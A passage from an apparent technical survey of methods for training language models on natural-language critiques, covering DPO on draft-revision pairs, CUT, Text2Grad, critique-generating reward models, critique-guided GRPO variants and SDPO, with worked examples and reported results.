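The simplest conversion treats the revision as the better output $y^+$ and the draft as the worse output $y^-$, then applies DPO. Nobody has to compare the two, because the method assumes the revision is better. ILF trains on the revision alone, whereas DPO also uses the draft as an example of what to avoid.

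The DPO loss suggests why it might help if the two outputs are nearly the same. It depends on the difference between two sums over tokens:

$$\sum_t \log \frac{\pi(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t})} \;-\; \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})}.$$

Both programs begin with the same tokens, up to `return sum(lst`. These tokens add the same amount to each sum and cancel, so the loss depends only on the choice between `[::2])` and `)`. If the better program had used a loop and other variable names, those differences would also have stayed in the loss, and the policy would have needed many more pairs to learn which difference mattered.

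*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) builds preference pairs from human feedback. Llama 3.1 8B answered difficult questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. Four annotators read two answers to each question and picked the better one. They also highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list, such as "It's too wordy", with the option of adding a comment. The data cover 277 answers, with 1,303 disliked passages and 145 liked ones. Most of this feedback is less detailed than a free-form critique, but it is attached to specific passages.

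Llama then rewrote each answer one disliked passage at a time, from left to right. An answer with five disliked passages therefore has six versions, and each version forms a pair with the next. The researchers trained Llama on several kinds of pairs and computed Elo ratings from head-to-head comparisons of the resulting models:

| Training pairs | Number | Elo, human judges | Elo, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
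| None | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| Two sampled answers, ranked by a person | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Draft and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Draft and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Neighbouring versions, reduced set | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Neighbouring versions, full set | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

The full set of neighbouring versions beat ordinary ranking by 169 points with human judges, which corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. The human test was small, and the 95% interval runs from 4 to 247 points, but the lead was also clear with the model judge. Giving the feedback took annotators only slightly longer than ranking alone, at 455 seconds per pair of answers compared with 419.

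These results favour revisions over ranked samples, but they don't show that smaller differences are better. With 277 pairs each, neighbouring versions and final rewrites practically tied, as human judges put the neighbouring versions 8 points ahead and the model judge put the final rewrites 15 points ahead. First edits are as minimal as the changes between neighbouring versions, yet the model judge scored them much lower than final rewrites. A first edit always repairs the earliest disliked passage and leaves the later faults in the preferred answer. The variety of the repairs and the quality of the better answer may therefore matter more than the size of the difference. Some closeness may still help, because a final rewrite is probably closer to its draft than a separately sampled answer would be.

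The experiment also had no revisions written without the annotators' feedback, so it is unclear how much that feedback contributed. A revision can be preferred to its draft for reasons the critic never mentioned. Suppose the refiner adds the slice to the summing function but also writes a docstring and renames `lst` to `numbers`. Training on this pair would then teach the policy to do all three. Scheurer and colleagues found that people tended to prefer revisions to drafts even when the refiner had seen no critique. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) describes a way to make close pairs without human critique. A stronger model makes small changes to an answer to improve its clarity, correctness and engagement, and the result becomes the preferred answer.

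The assumption that every revision is an improvement can also fail. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that a half-edited answer may be worse than the version before it because its style or aims are inconsistent. Asking a model to check the order of each pair does not fully solve this, since model judges often miss the correction that the critique prompted.

Close pairs can also make DPO unstable. The loss depends only on the gap between the two outputs' log-probabilities, so it improves if the draft's falls by 3 and the revision's falls by 1, even though the policy becomes less likely to write either. When CH-Wang and colleagues used DPO on neighbouring versions, training sometimes broke down completely. They tried four losses for each kind of pair and kept the one that did best on validation data. For all the revision pairs, this was APO-down, which suits pairs with small differences.

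### Finding the tokens to make less likely

A pair needs a good revision. Xu, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Reasons to Reject?*, do without one by using the critique to find the faulty tokens in the draft. Their method, Contrastive Unlikelihood Training (CUT), computes the probability of each token of the draft twice. The first time, the model's input includes the real critique $c^-$. The second time, it includes a false compliment $c^+$ instead. A model that has read "it sums every element" should expect the mistake more than a model that has read "perfect". CUT flags token $t$ if

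$$\pi(y_t \mid x, c^-, y_{<t}) > \lambda\, \pi(y_t \mid x, c^+, y_{<t}),$$

where $\lambda$ is 1.1 or 1.2. With invented probabilities, the summing function might look like this:

| Token | After the critique | After the compliment | Ratio | Flagged at λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.01 | No |
| `sum` | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.06 | No |
| `lst` | 0.93 | 0.90 | 1.03 | No |
| `)` | 0.92 | 0.55 | 1.67 | Yes |

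Tokens without a flag get the ordinary fine-tuning loss. Each flagged token gets an *unlikelihood loss*, which lowers its probability:

$$-\alpha\, \pi(y_t \mid x, c^-, y_{<t})^{\gamma}\, \log\big(1 - \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are constants. The probability inside the logarithm depends on the prompt without the critique, so the lesson applies to the model's first attempt. Leaving out the weight in front, the loss is 1.61 if the model gives the bracket a probability of 0.8, and 0.11 if it gives it 0.1. A further loss term trains the model to write the bad draft when the critique is in its input, which is hindsight conditioning.

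In this example, CUT penalizes the closing bracket, although the actual mistake is the missing slice before it. When something is missing, CUT can only penalize what the model wrote in its place. This could be a serious limitation for summaries, since most critiques in Scheurer and colleagues' data were about missing content. The penalty also doesn't teach the model what to write instead. For example, `sum(lst[1::2])` also avoids a closing bracket at that position, but it starts with the wrong element.

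CUT can also miss confident mistakes. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, at $\lambda = 1.2$ the rule never flags a token whose probability after the compliment is above 0.83.

Xu and colleagues compared CUT with earlier methods using the same 1,317 critiques of answers to varied tasks. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of DaVinci003, an older OpenAI model.

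| Training | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 Chat 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87% | 81.09% |
| Predict the answer, then the critique | 7.11% | 33.21% |
| Hindsight conditioning | 10.22% | 36.67% |
| Imitate revisions | 4.01% | 79.31% |
| DPO on draft and revision | 3.11% | 83.22% |
| CUT | 61.06% | 90.73% |

The untuned model had not learned to follow instructions, so much of its gain may come from learning to answer requests at all. The chat model's results, in the second column, better show what the critiques added. Two of the methods made the chat model much worse, probably because they use flawed answers as targets. Revision pairs helped it a little and the untuned model hardly at all, which makes sense because each model wrote its own revisions and the untuned one was unlikely to write good ones.

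When Xu and colleagues penalised every token of the flawed answers, training failed to converge, which shows that the penalty must be selective. But their ablations did not include random tokens or critiques of other answers, so they don't show how well the critique selects the tokens to penalise.

CUT also needed critiques that identified mistakes. It worked poorly with GPT-4's comments in UltraFeedback, a public dataset, because they tended to praise the answers. Xu and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write new comments that pointed out errors. With 1,000 prompts, CUT then beat DPO on AlpacaEval by 37.54 points for one model and 23.04 for another. DPO used the dataset's existing scores for the same answers, so the comparison also reflects the new annotation.

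In another experiment, GPT-4 criticised 1,000 of the chat model's own answers per round. The win rate reached 91.68% after four rounds and fell to 90.68% in the fifth. The paper says the first round worked better than training on the 1,317 existing critiques, but its table gives 89.75% for the first round and 90.73% for the existing critiques. Critiques of the model's own mistakes had no visible advantage in this comparison, though the tasks and numbers of examples differed.

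### Rewards for parts of an output

Ling and Fidler (2017) rewarded individual phrases of a caption. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) applies a similar idea to language models. GPT-4o reasons about the quality of an output, writes a critique, and then quotes the good and bad passages based on that critique. An 8-billion-parameter reward model learns to produce both the critique and the quotations. During reinforcement learning, it marks the passages in each new output, and each token gets a reward $\delta_t$ of +1 if it lies in a good passage, −1 if it lies in a bad one, and 0 otherwise.

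The rewards then go into PPO. Leaving out the KL penalty and the baseline that PPO subtracts, the signal for token $t$ is

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} g^{\,k-t}\, \delta_k,$$

where $T$ is the length of the output and $g$ is a discount of about 0.95. Each token answers for its own mark and, to a lesser degree, for those that follow. If a mistake occurs 20 tokens before the end, marking it on the spot gives it $0.95^{-20} \approx 2.8$ times the weight that it would have in a score at the end. That is an advantage only if the marks are right.

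The marks are much more reliable for code than for other text. The table compares the reward model's negative marks with GPT-4o's.

| Task | Share of its negative marks that GPT-4o also made | Share of GPT-4o's negative marks that it found |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 84% | 71% |
| Summaries | 58% | 43% |
| General questions | 46% | 22% |

On general questions, more than half the tokens that the reward model penalised were ones GPT-4o had not marked as bad. Human raters accepted 82% of the annotations on these questions and 94% on code. Their acceptance differs from agreement with GPT-4o, because a rater can find a marked passage reasonable even if GPT-4o would have quoted another one.

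The policies nevertheless improved. ROUGE-L measures overlap with human summaries, and the code score is the average pass@1 on four tests.

| Training | Summaries, ROUGE-L | Code | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.195 | 61.1% | 22.6% |
| DPO | 0.224 | 61.0% | 32.6% |
| ILF | 0.259 | 62.3% | 30.1% |
| PPO with one score per output | 0.262 | 62.5% | 32.4% |
| Text2Grad, marks without critiques | 0.275 | 59.2% | 28.6% |
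| Text2Grad | 0.291 | 66.1% | 34.7% |

In the fifth row, GPT-4o marked passages without first explaining its judgement, and the code policy ended up worse than before training. The policy never reads the critiques, so they must help by improving the marks.

Nearly all of these critiques came from GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues also tested human feedback on the summaries, which gave a ROUGE-L of 0.286, almost the same as GPT-4o's 0.291. When they labelled about 70% of the tokens instead of 30%, the score fell to 0.196, apparently because many of the extra marks were on words that didn't affect quality.

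Like CUT, span rewards have trouble with omissions. In one published example, a function must decide whether two strings of brackets balance when joined in either order. The critique is that the code never checks the joined strings, but the penalty is applied to the loop the model did write. The policy still has to find the missing check by sampling. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses critiques to guide that search.

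### Reward models that explain before they score

Ankner and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a reward model write a critique of an answer, then base its score on both the answer and the critique. A reward model that has written "this sums every element" should be more likely to give the summing function a low score. Their method needed example critiques from a stronger model.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, removed the need for a stronger model. Their method, Critic-RM, starts with human preference pairs and has four steps:

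1. The model writes several critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10.
2. The researchers keep a pair only if the answer that people preferred has the higher average score.
3. The same model improves the remaining critiques, either by summarising them or by ranking them and keeping the best.
4. The model learns to write these critiques, and in the last pass over the data the emphasis moves to predicting the reward. Reward models tend to overfit when they train on the same pairs more than once, so this part comes late.

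The reward loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with critiques added to the input:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+, c^+) - r(x, y^-, c^-)\big),$$

where $c^+$ and $c^-$ are now the critiques of the better and worse answers. The method improved the accuracy of reward modelling by 3.7% to 7.3% over standard reward models and model judges.

The filter in the second step checks the scores but not the reasons, so a critic that prefers the sliced program because it "looks more professional" passes just as easily as one that noticed the slice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' critiques with human ones to measure how often models reach the right verdict for bad reasons. Among correct verdicts, the critique was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. This almost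 never happened in mathematics, because guessing an answer is much harder than guessing which of two answers is better.

These figures may be too high, because a critique can differ from a person's and still be sound. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better but hardly at all on which passages to mark.

The same human critiques can also train the reward model to give better reasons. Wang and colleagues gave it a reward of

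$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output has the wrong format,} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong,} \\ 1 + w\,q & \text{if the verdict is right,} \end{cases}$$

where $w$ is a weight and $q$ is 1 if the critique's main arguments match the human ones well enough, and 0 otherwise. For pairs without human critiques, a second model learned to predict this reward.

In a test on 49 examples, GPT-5 mini judged whether a critique was sound with 86% accuracy when it could compare it with a human critique, and 49% when it could not. The extra reward had a modest effect on the reward model's verdicts. The paper reports an average accuracy of 64.8% over seven tests with the extra reward and 61.6% without it, but the seven scores with the reward average only 63.4%. The difference was more noticeable when the reward models were used to train policies. Model judges preferred a policy trained with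 this reward model in 52% of comparisons, and one trained with the verdict-only version in 39%.

*EnGRICH* keeps more of what the person wrote. It turns human critiques into lists of points that a good critique should cover, and trains a model to write such lists for new pairs. For the two summing programs, the points might be that one adds every element and that the other takes every second element. The quality $q$ is then

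$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e},$$

where $m$ is the number of points the critique gets right, $u$ the number it omits and $e$ the number it gets wrong. A critique that makes the first point and omits the second scores 0.67, and one that praises only the variable names scores 0. If every attempt at a pair reaches the wrong verdict, the reward model also gets to see which points it missed and tries again.

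The experiments used 60,000 preference pairs, 12,000 of them with human critiques. The table gives average accuracy on seven tests.

| Training signal | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Verdict and similarity to human critiques | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| *EnGRICH* | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Reducing the human critiques to one similarity score brought almost no benefit here, while breaking them into individual points added about 3 percentage points. The human critiques alone were not enough to produce this gain. When the researchers stopped updating the model that wrote the lists after its initial training on human critiques, Gemma's average fell to 66.7%, slightly below verdict-only training. The gain also disappeared when they applied the lists only to the 12,000 pairs with human critiques. The method seems to work because it extends a limited number of critiques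 to many pairs that have only a label.

A policy trained with any of these reward models receives only its verdicts, not the explanations, so the critiques can help the policy only by making those verdicts more accurate. The critiques seemed to help. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions, a small Qwen policy scored 84.8% before training, 83.7% after training with the verdict-only reward model, and 87.1% after training with the reward model from *EnGRICH*.

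## Critique-guided revisions inside reinforcement learning

Even a reward model that generates explanations can only score what the policy has already written. If the policy never writes a good answer to a hard problem, there is nothing to reward. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 use critiques during training to help the policy write a good answer, then reinforce that answer. They build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular reinforcement learning method for language models.

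### When every attempt fails

For each prompt $x$, GRPO samples $N$ outputs from the policy and gives each one a reward $R_i$. It then calculates how far each reward lies above or below the group's average, in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_N)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_N)}.$$

This number is the output's *advantage*. PPO trains a second network to estimate what reward to expect, whereas GRPO simply uses the group average. If two of eight programs pass their tests, the average is 0.25. Each passing program gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. GRPO then maximises

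$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_t \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. All tokens of an output share its advantage, and the clipping discourages large changes in a single update. A common variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division by the standard deviation and by the length, so the advantages in the example become 0.75 and −0.25.

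If all eight programs fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is 0, so the policy learns nothing from the rewards. This happens often on hard problems. A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time fails all eight attempts in 66% of groups, and one that solves it 1% of the time fails all eight in 92%.

A critique can break this deadlock. If it raises the chance of success on each attempt from 1% to 20%, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises from 8% to 83%. But the policy achieves these successes with the critique in its input, and training still has to teach it to succeed without the critique.

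### Why training on two attempts barely helps the first

The most obvious approach is to treat the draft $y_0$, the critique and the revision $y_1$ as one exchange and maximise the total reward, $\mathbb{E}[R(x, y_0) + R(x, y_1)]$. This makes a good revision more likely when the prompt includes the draft and the critique, but a user's prompt never includes them.

Song and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way, with critiques from the much larger Qwen3-235B. In Shortest Path, where the model has to find a route through a grid, its second attempts reached 83.6% accuracy. Its first attempts reached only 38.4%, about the same as the 38.5% after ordinary GRPO without critiques. In Knights and Knaves, a puzzle about who is lying, second attempts reached 63.6% and first attempts 35.2%, slightly below the 37.3% of ordinary GRPO.

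The reward may be part of the reason. The exchange normally ended once an answer was correct, so unless the second reward was discounted, a model earned as much for succeeding on its second try as on its first. It therefore had little incentive to improve its first attempt.

The one exception was Binary Matrix, a puzzle in which the model calculates each cell's distance to the nearest zero. Two-attempt training raised first-attempt accuracy on it to 95.0%, compared with 12.5% for ordinary GRPO. The model uses the same weights for both attempts, so a procedure it learns while revising can sometimes carry over to its first attempts, though the other puzzles show that this transfer is unreliable.

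### Using revisions to train the first attempt

In Song and colleagues' *self-distillation* method, the policy learns to write its revisions from the prompt alone. Writing $x'$ for the prompt with the draft and critique, the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x')}\big[(R(x, y_1) - b)\, \nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x)\big],$$

where $b$ is a baseline that decides which revisions count as good. With $b = 0$ and rewards of 0 or 1, this is refine-then-imitate training. The full method also applies ordinary reinforcement learning to both attempts, with a weight of 0.1.

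The choice of baseline matters more than it might seem. GRPO would use the average reward of the revisions. Suppose the policy writes eight revisions and each has a 95% chance of being right. The probability that all eight have the same reward is

$$0.95^8 + 0.05^8 \approx 0.66,$$

so about 66% of groups produce no update. The better the critiques work, the less the policy learns from them.

Song and colleagues instead use the average reward of the first attempts as the baseline. If two of the eight first attempts and all eight revisions are right, each revision gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The updates then shrink only as the first attempts improve. When every first attempt fails, the baseline is 0, so correct revisions get an advantage of 1 and wrong ones have no effect. The method therefore differs from imitating correct revisions only on prompts that the policy sometimes solves.

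They also considered subtracting each draft's own reward from its revision's reward. This would usually be noisier and would ignore a good revision whenever the draft was already right.

The gradient omits the importance weights $\pi(y_1 \mid x) / \pi(y_1 \mid x')$ because they made training unstable. On AIME 2024 problems, the logarithm of the ratio between these two probabilities averaged 142 for a whole revision, so the probabilities typically differed by a factor of around $10^{62}$. This makes the exact weights useless, and clipping them token by token did not solve the problem. However, the proof that the first-attempt baseline adds no bias assumes the weights are included, so the case for the final method is mostly empirical.

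### Learning to predict the critique

The second method, *feedback prediction*, resembles Weston's forward prediction, with the critique $c$ in place of the teacher's reply. It adds the loss

$$L = -\log \pi(c \mid x, y_0)$$

to two-attempt reinforcement learning, with a weight of 0.2.

This loss does not train the policy on correct answers, so it is not obvious why it should improve the policy's own answers. In the summing example, a model that can predict "sums every element instead of every other one" has to represent both what the program does and what the task requires. That representation could also help it write the right program.

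Song and colleagues develop this argument mathematically for a simplified policy. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of attempts succeed, the policy needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ attempts to estimate reliably how any one change to its parameters would affect the reward, or about a thousand attempts if one in a thousand succeeds. The few successes may also be so similar that they improve only a small part of the model's internal representation. Critiques accompany failures as well as successes, so they can train other parts if they are varied enough. Their theorem shows that predicting critiques changes the representation, but it doesn't show that accuracy rises. It also assumes that all attempts come from the policy as it was at the start of training.

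The trained model can also critique its own answers when no critic is available. With up to five rounds of self-critique, it improved more than models trained only with rewards, although the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

### What the two methods achieved

The table shows first-attempt accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, with Qwen3-235B as the critic. DAPO and DeepMath are sets of math training problems.

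| Test | Before training | GRPO | Two-attempt GRPO | Self-distillation | Feedback prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |

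The gains on Knights and Knaves and Shortest Path are very large. In Shortest Path, the model trained with ordinary GRPO got stuck answering "infeasible" for every grid. A critique could point out that a particular move was legal, and the model would start searching again. But the test puzzles came from the same generator as the 19,800 training puzzles, so the model only had to master one narrow kind of problem.

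On MATH500, whose problems are more varied, the methods beat GRPO by only 2 to 8 points. Much of the critiques' benefit also did not carry over to the first attempt. After training on DAPO, the self-distilled model got 54.8% right on its first attempt and 72.5% on its second, which it made with a critique, though some of that gap comes from having another try.

Song and colleagues tested whether the content of the critiques mattered by replacing each one with a sentence stating whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation then did worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500. With plain two-attempt GRPO, first attempts at Knights and Knaves changed little, as one would expect if neither kind of feedback affected them. These results are good evidence that the policy learned from more than the verdict, but the critiques may have helped either by explaining the mistake or simply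 by giving the answer.

### Other ways to bring revisions into GRPO

Critique-GRPO, *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) and the group-level method of Huang and colleagues all use revisions to rescue failed groups, but they differ in when and how they use them.

| Method | Main critic | When revisions enter the update | What the policy learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique-GRPO | GPT-4o | For every question | Seven drafts and one revision, from the question alone |
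| MulFeRL | GPT-4o | When all eight drafts fail | Groups of revisions, with the critique still in the input |
| Group-level feedback | Qwen3-235B | When all drafts fail | One good revision in place of a failed draft, from the prompt alone |

In Critique-GRPO, the policy revises each of its drafts, and one revision, correct if possible, is added to the group. If all seven drafts fail and the revision succeeds, the average reward is 1/8, so the revision has an advantage of 7/8 and each draft has −1/8. GRPO would have learned nothing from the seven drafts alone, because their advantages would all be zero. To help the policy learn most from the unfamiliar parts of a revision, Zhang and colleagues pass the probability $p$ of each of its tokens through the function $p/(p + \gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a token with a probability of 0.1 gets 2.8 times as much weight in the gradient as one with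 a probability of 0.9.

They varied the critique during training, which helps separate the effect of its content from the effect of the extra revision. The table gives average accuracy on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO, no critique | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| Critique-GRPO, told only "incorrect" | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Critique-GRPO, also told the right answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
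| Critique-GRPO, full critiques | 47.1% | 68.3% |

Verdicts alone produced about two fifths of the total gain, and the content of the critiques added about 2 more points. These differences are small and fragile. For Qwen2.5-7B, more than 80% of the gain over Dr. GRPO came from eleven more correct answers on two competition tests with 70 questions in total.

MulFeRL uses critiques only when every draft in a group fails. GPT-4o reads the eight failures in pairs and merges its comments into one critique, which names the main mistake and lists steps to fix it. The policy then writes eight revisions with this critique in a fixed slot at the start of its reasoning. If only some revisions succeed, GRPO compares them as usual. If all eight succeed, GRPO would again have nothing to compare, so the method uses a loss similar to DPO's, with the revisions as the better outputs and the previous failures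 as the worse ones. If all eight fail, the policy gets one more critique and eight more tries.

Both losses keep the critique in the model's input, so the policy never practises writing a revision from the problem alone. Song and colleagues' results suggest that such training should hardly improve first attempts, but here it did. The fixed slot may explain why, since without a critic the model can write its own warnings and plan there before it starts to reason. The format alone cannot explain the gain, because GRPO did worse when Li and colleagues gave it the same format.

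They also ran several competing methods on the same training problems, with GPT-4o as the critic. These are average first-attempt accuracies on eight tests:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6% | 61.2% |
| Feedback prediction | 39.1% | 62.8% |
| Critique-GRPO | 42.8% | 63.7% |
| Imitating GPT-4o, at the same cost in GPT-4o use | 44.1% | 66.2% |
| MulFeRL | 46.3% | 68.4% |

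Feedback prediction, which worked well on the puzzles, brought almost no benefit here. The researchers had an interest in their own method and may have tuned the others less well, but Song and colleagues' own gains in mathematics were also modest. MulFeRL could also use more computation, making up to 24 attempts at a hard problem where GRPO made eight. A version trained with verdicts alone would show how much the critiques added beyond those extra attempts. The researchers trained one, but they report its accuracy only after another round of feedback at test time.

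The group-level method gives the policy several failed attempts and their critiques at once, because different failures may each contain part of a solution. It also trains the policy to revise, so that later revisions become more useful. Huang and colleagues tried it on ordinary chat requests, which have no answer key. An attempt counted as a success if a model judge preferred it to a reference answer by GPT-4o.

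On six measures of chat and writing, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 50.2 with this method, 40.9 with Critique-GRPO and 39.9 with GRPO using the same kind of reward. Nearly half of the lead over Critique-GRPO comes from one score that looks like an error, because the results table implies a 61% improvement over GRPO on that measure but the text gives 12.7%. Excluding that measure, the lead over Critique-GRPO is 5.9 points. For Qwen3-8B, which started much stronger, the lead is 2.3 points, and Critique-GRPO did no better than GRPO.

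In chat, the method also depends on the judge recognising a successful revision, and model judges often failed to do this in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiments.

### Critics that may know the answer

In the main experiments, the critic was a larger or more capable model than the model being trained, which had 4 to 8 billion parameters. Such a critic can often solve the problem itself, and its critiques may reveal the solution. Song and colleagues' critic did not see an answer key, but one of its published critiques lists every step of the correct path through a grid. Another corrects an addition, which reveals the final answer. A sample critique in Zhang and colleagues' paper also ends with the right answer. They asked GPT-4o to try again whenever its verdict disagreed with the answer key.

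Li and colleagues told GPT-4o not to reveal answers. But in their comparison, a small model that imitated GPT-4o's solutions, without any critiques, achieved about 70% of MulFeRL's improvement over GRPO. Song and colleagues made no such comparison, so their puzzle results may partly reflect a small model learning solutions from a large one.

Experiments in which a model learned from its own critiques are more convincing evidence that critiques themselves help. With the untrained Qwen3-4B as its own critic, MulFeRL reached 65.6%, compared with 61.2% for GRPO and 68.4% with GPT-4o's critiques. More than half of the gain over GRPO was therefore possible without a stronger model, although the critic was still told, based on the answer key, that every attempt had failed. Zhang and colleagues report a similar result for Qwen3-8B, which solved 66.7% of AIME 2024 problems after learning from its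 own critiques and 50.0% after GRPO, a difference of five problems.

When Qwen3-4B received poor critiques from the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, MulFeRL did no better than GRPO, and Critique-GRPO and feedback prediction scored about 3 points lower than GRPO.

None of these experiments used human critics, so it is hard to know where people would fall in this range. A person might explain a mistake more clearly than GPT-4o, or might notice that an answer is wrong without being able to solve the problem. People may also disagree about what needs fixing. Song and colleagues expect such feedback to need filtering, but they did not test this.

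Human critics would also have to keep up with training, because the policy keeps making new mistakes. In the Shortest Path experiment, the policy wrote 256 first attempts at each of about 616 steps, or roughly 158,000 in total. That is about 30 times the number of human critiques in Scheurer and colleagues' largest experiment. MulFeRL's settings allow at most 12,800 merged critiques, and the number falls as the policy solves more problems on its own. People would still have to write a lot, but the amount is closer to what researchers have paid for in the past.

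## Using the model that has read the feedback as a token-by-token teacher

In Critique-GRPO and MulFeRL, the policy writes new attempts after reading a critique. Writing them takes time, and if they all fail, the policy learns little from the critique. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, January 2026) introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which skips this step. The model recomputes the probability of each token in its own draft with the feedback in context, and the change in probability is the training signal. Song and colleagues also call their method self-distillation, but theirs samples revisions and trains on them.

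### Scoring the draft a second time

The model plays two roles. As the student, it sees only the prompt $x$ and writes the draft $y$. As the teacher, it also sees the feedback $f$ and an instruction to solve the original problem correctly. The teacher writes nothing. It goes through the draft and, at each position, computes how likely each possible next token is. SDPO then minimises

$$L = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \bar{\pi}(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big),$$

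where the bar means that training treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed. Otherwise, training could also reduce the loss by making the teacher ignore the feedback.

The gradient has the same form as in other policy-gradient methods, but every candidate token $v$ at every position gets its own advantage:

$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Suppose the student has written `return sum(lst` and the feedback says that the function adds up every element. With invented probabilities, the two main candidates for the next token might change like this:

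| Next token | Without feedback | With feedback | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[` | 0.3 | 0.9 | +1.10 |
| `)` | 0.5 | 0.05 | −2.30 |

Training makes the closing bracket less likely and the slice more likely, even though the draft doesn't contain a slice. A token that the feedback doesn't affect, such as `return`, gets an advantage close to zero. In a failed draft, GRPO would penalise `return` along with the mistake.

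Reading the critique makes the mistake more likely in CUT, whereas in SDPO the instruction to solve the problem should make it less likely. SDPO training can also raise the probability of a better token than the one the model wrote. However, the teacher only scores positions in the draft, so the student can't learn from this draft what to write after `[`. It would first have to write that bracket in a later attempt.

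Reading a draft is much faster than writing one, so SDPO takes little more computing time than GRPO. But its simplest form, in which the teacher changed with every update, was unstable. Accuracy in the coding experiment peaked at 36.1%, and training eventually broke down. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a teacher frozen at the starting model, and about 50% with one that was slowly updated toward the student.

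### Error messages and correct solutions

The coding experiment used LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 contest programming problems. The feedback resembled that of a coding website, such as an error message or a failed test with its input. Training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated attempts. Hübotter and colleagues also tried a form of refine-then-imitate training, fine-tuning the student on correct programs the teacher wrote. This reached 42.7% and required twice as many generated programs for the same number of steps.

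The teacher could also see a correct program if another of the student's attempts at the same problem had passed. An ablation compares the two kinds of help after 60 training steps:

| What the teacher saw | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Error messages and test results | 39.9% |
| A correct program by the student | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the draft | 44.5% |

Adding textual feedback therefore gave a result 5.7 points higher than using correct programs alone. According to the description of the teacher's prompt, error messages appear only when no attempt has passed, so they probably helped most on problems the model could not yet solve. Including the draft in the prompt made the teacher favour what the student had already written.

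In the experiments on science questions and tool use, the teacher saw only a correct answer from another attempt. SDPO averaged 70.2% on these tasks and GRPO 66.6%, but these runs provide no evidence about textual feedback. The coding runs did include textual feedback, but it came from a computer, so none of these experiments used human critiques.

The method also needs a model that can tell from the feedback what went wrong. SDPO beat GRPO clearly with the larger Qwen3 models and only slightly with the smaller ones. With the older Qwen2.5-1.5B, it did worse than GRPO.

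### Results on new problems

An important limitation of the coding result is that the model was evaluated on the same 131 problems it trained on. Training used half of each problem's tests, and evaluation used all of them. The result therefore measures whether the model's programs for familiar problems were correct, not whether the model had become better at programming.

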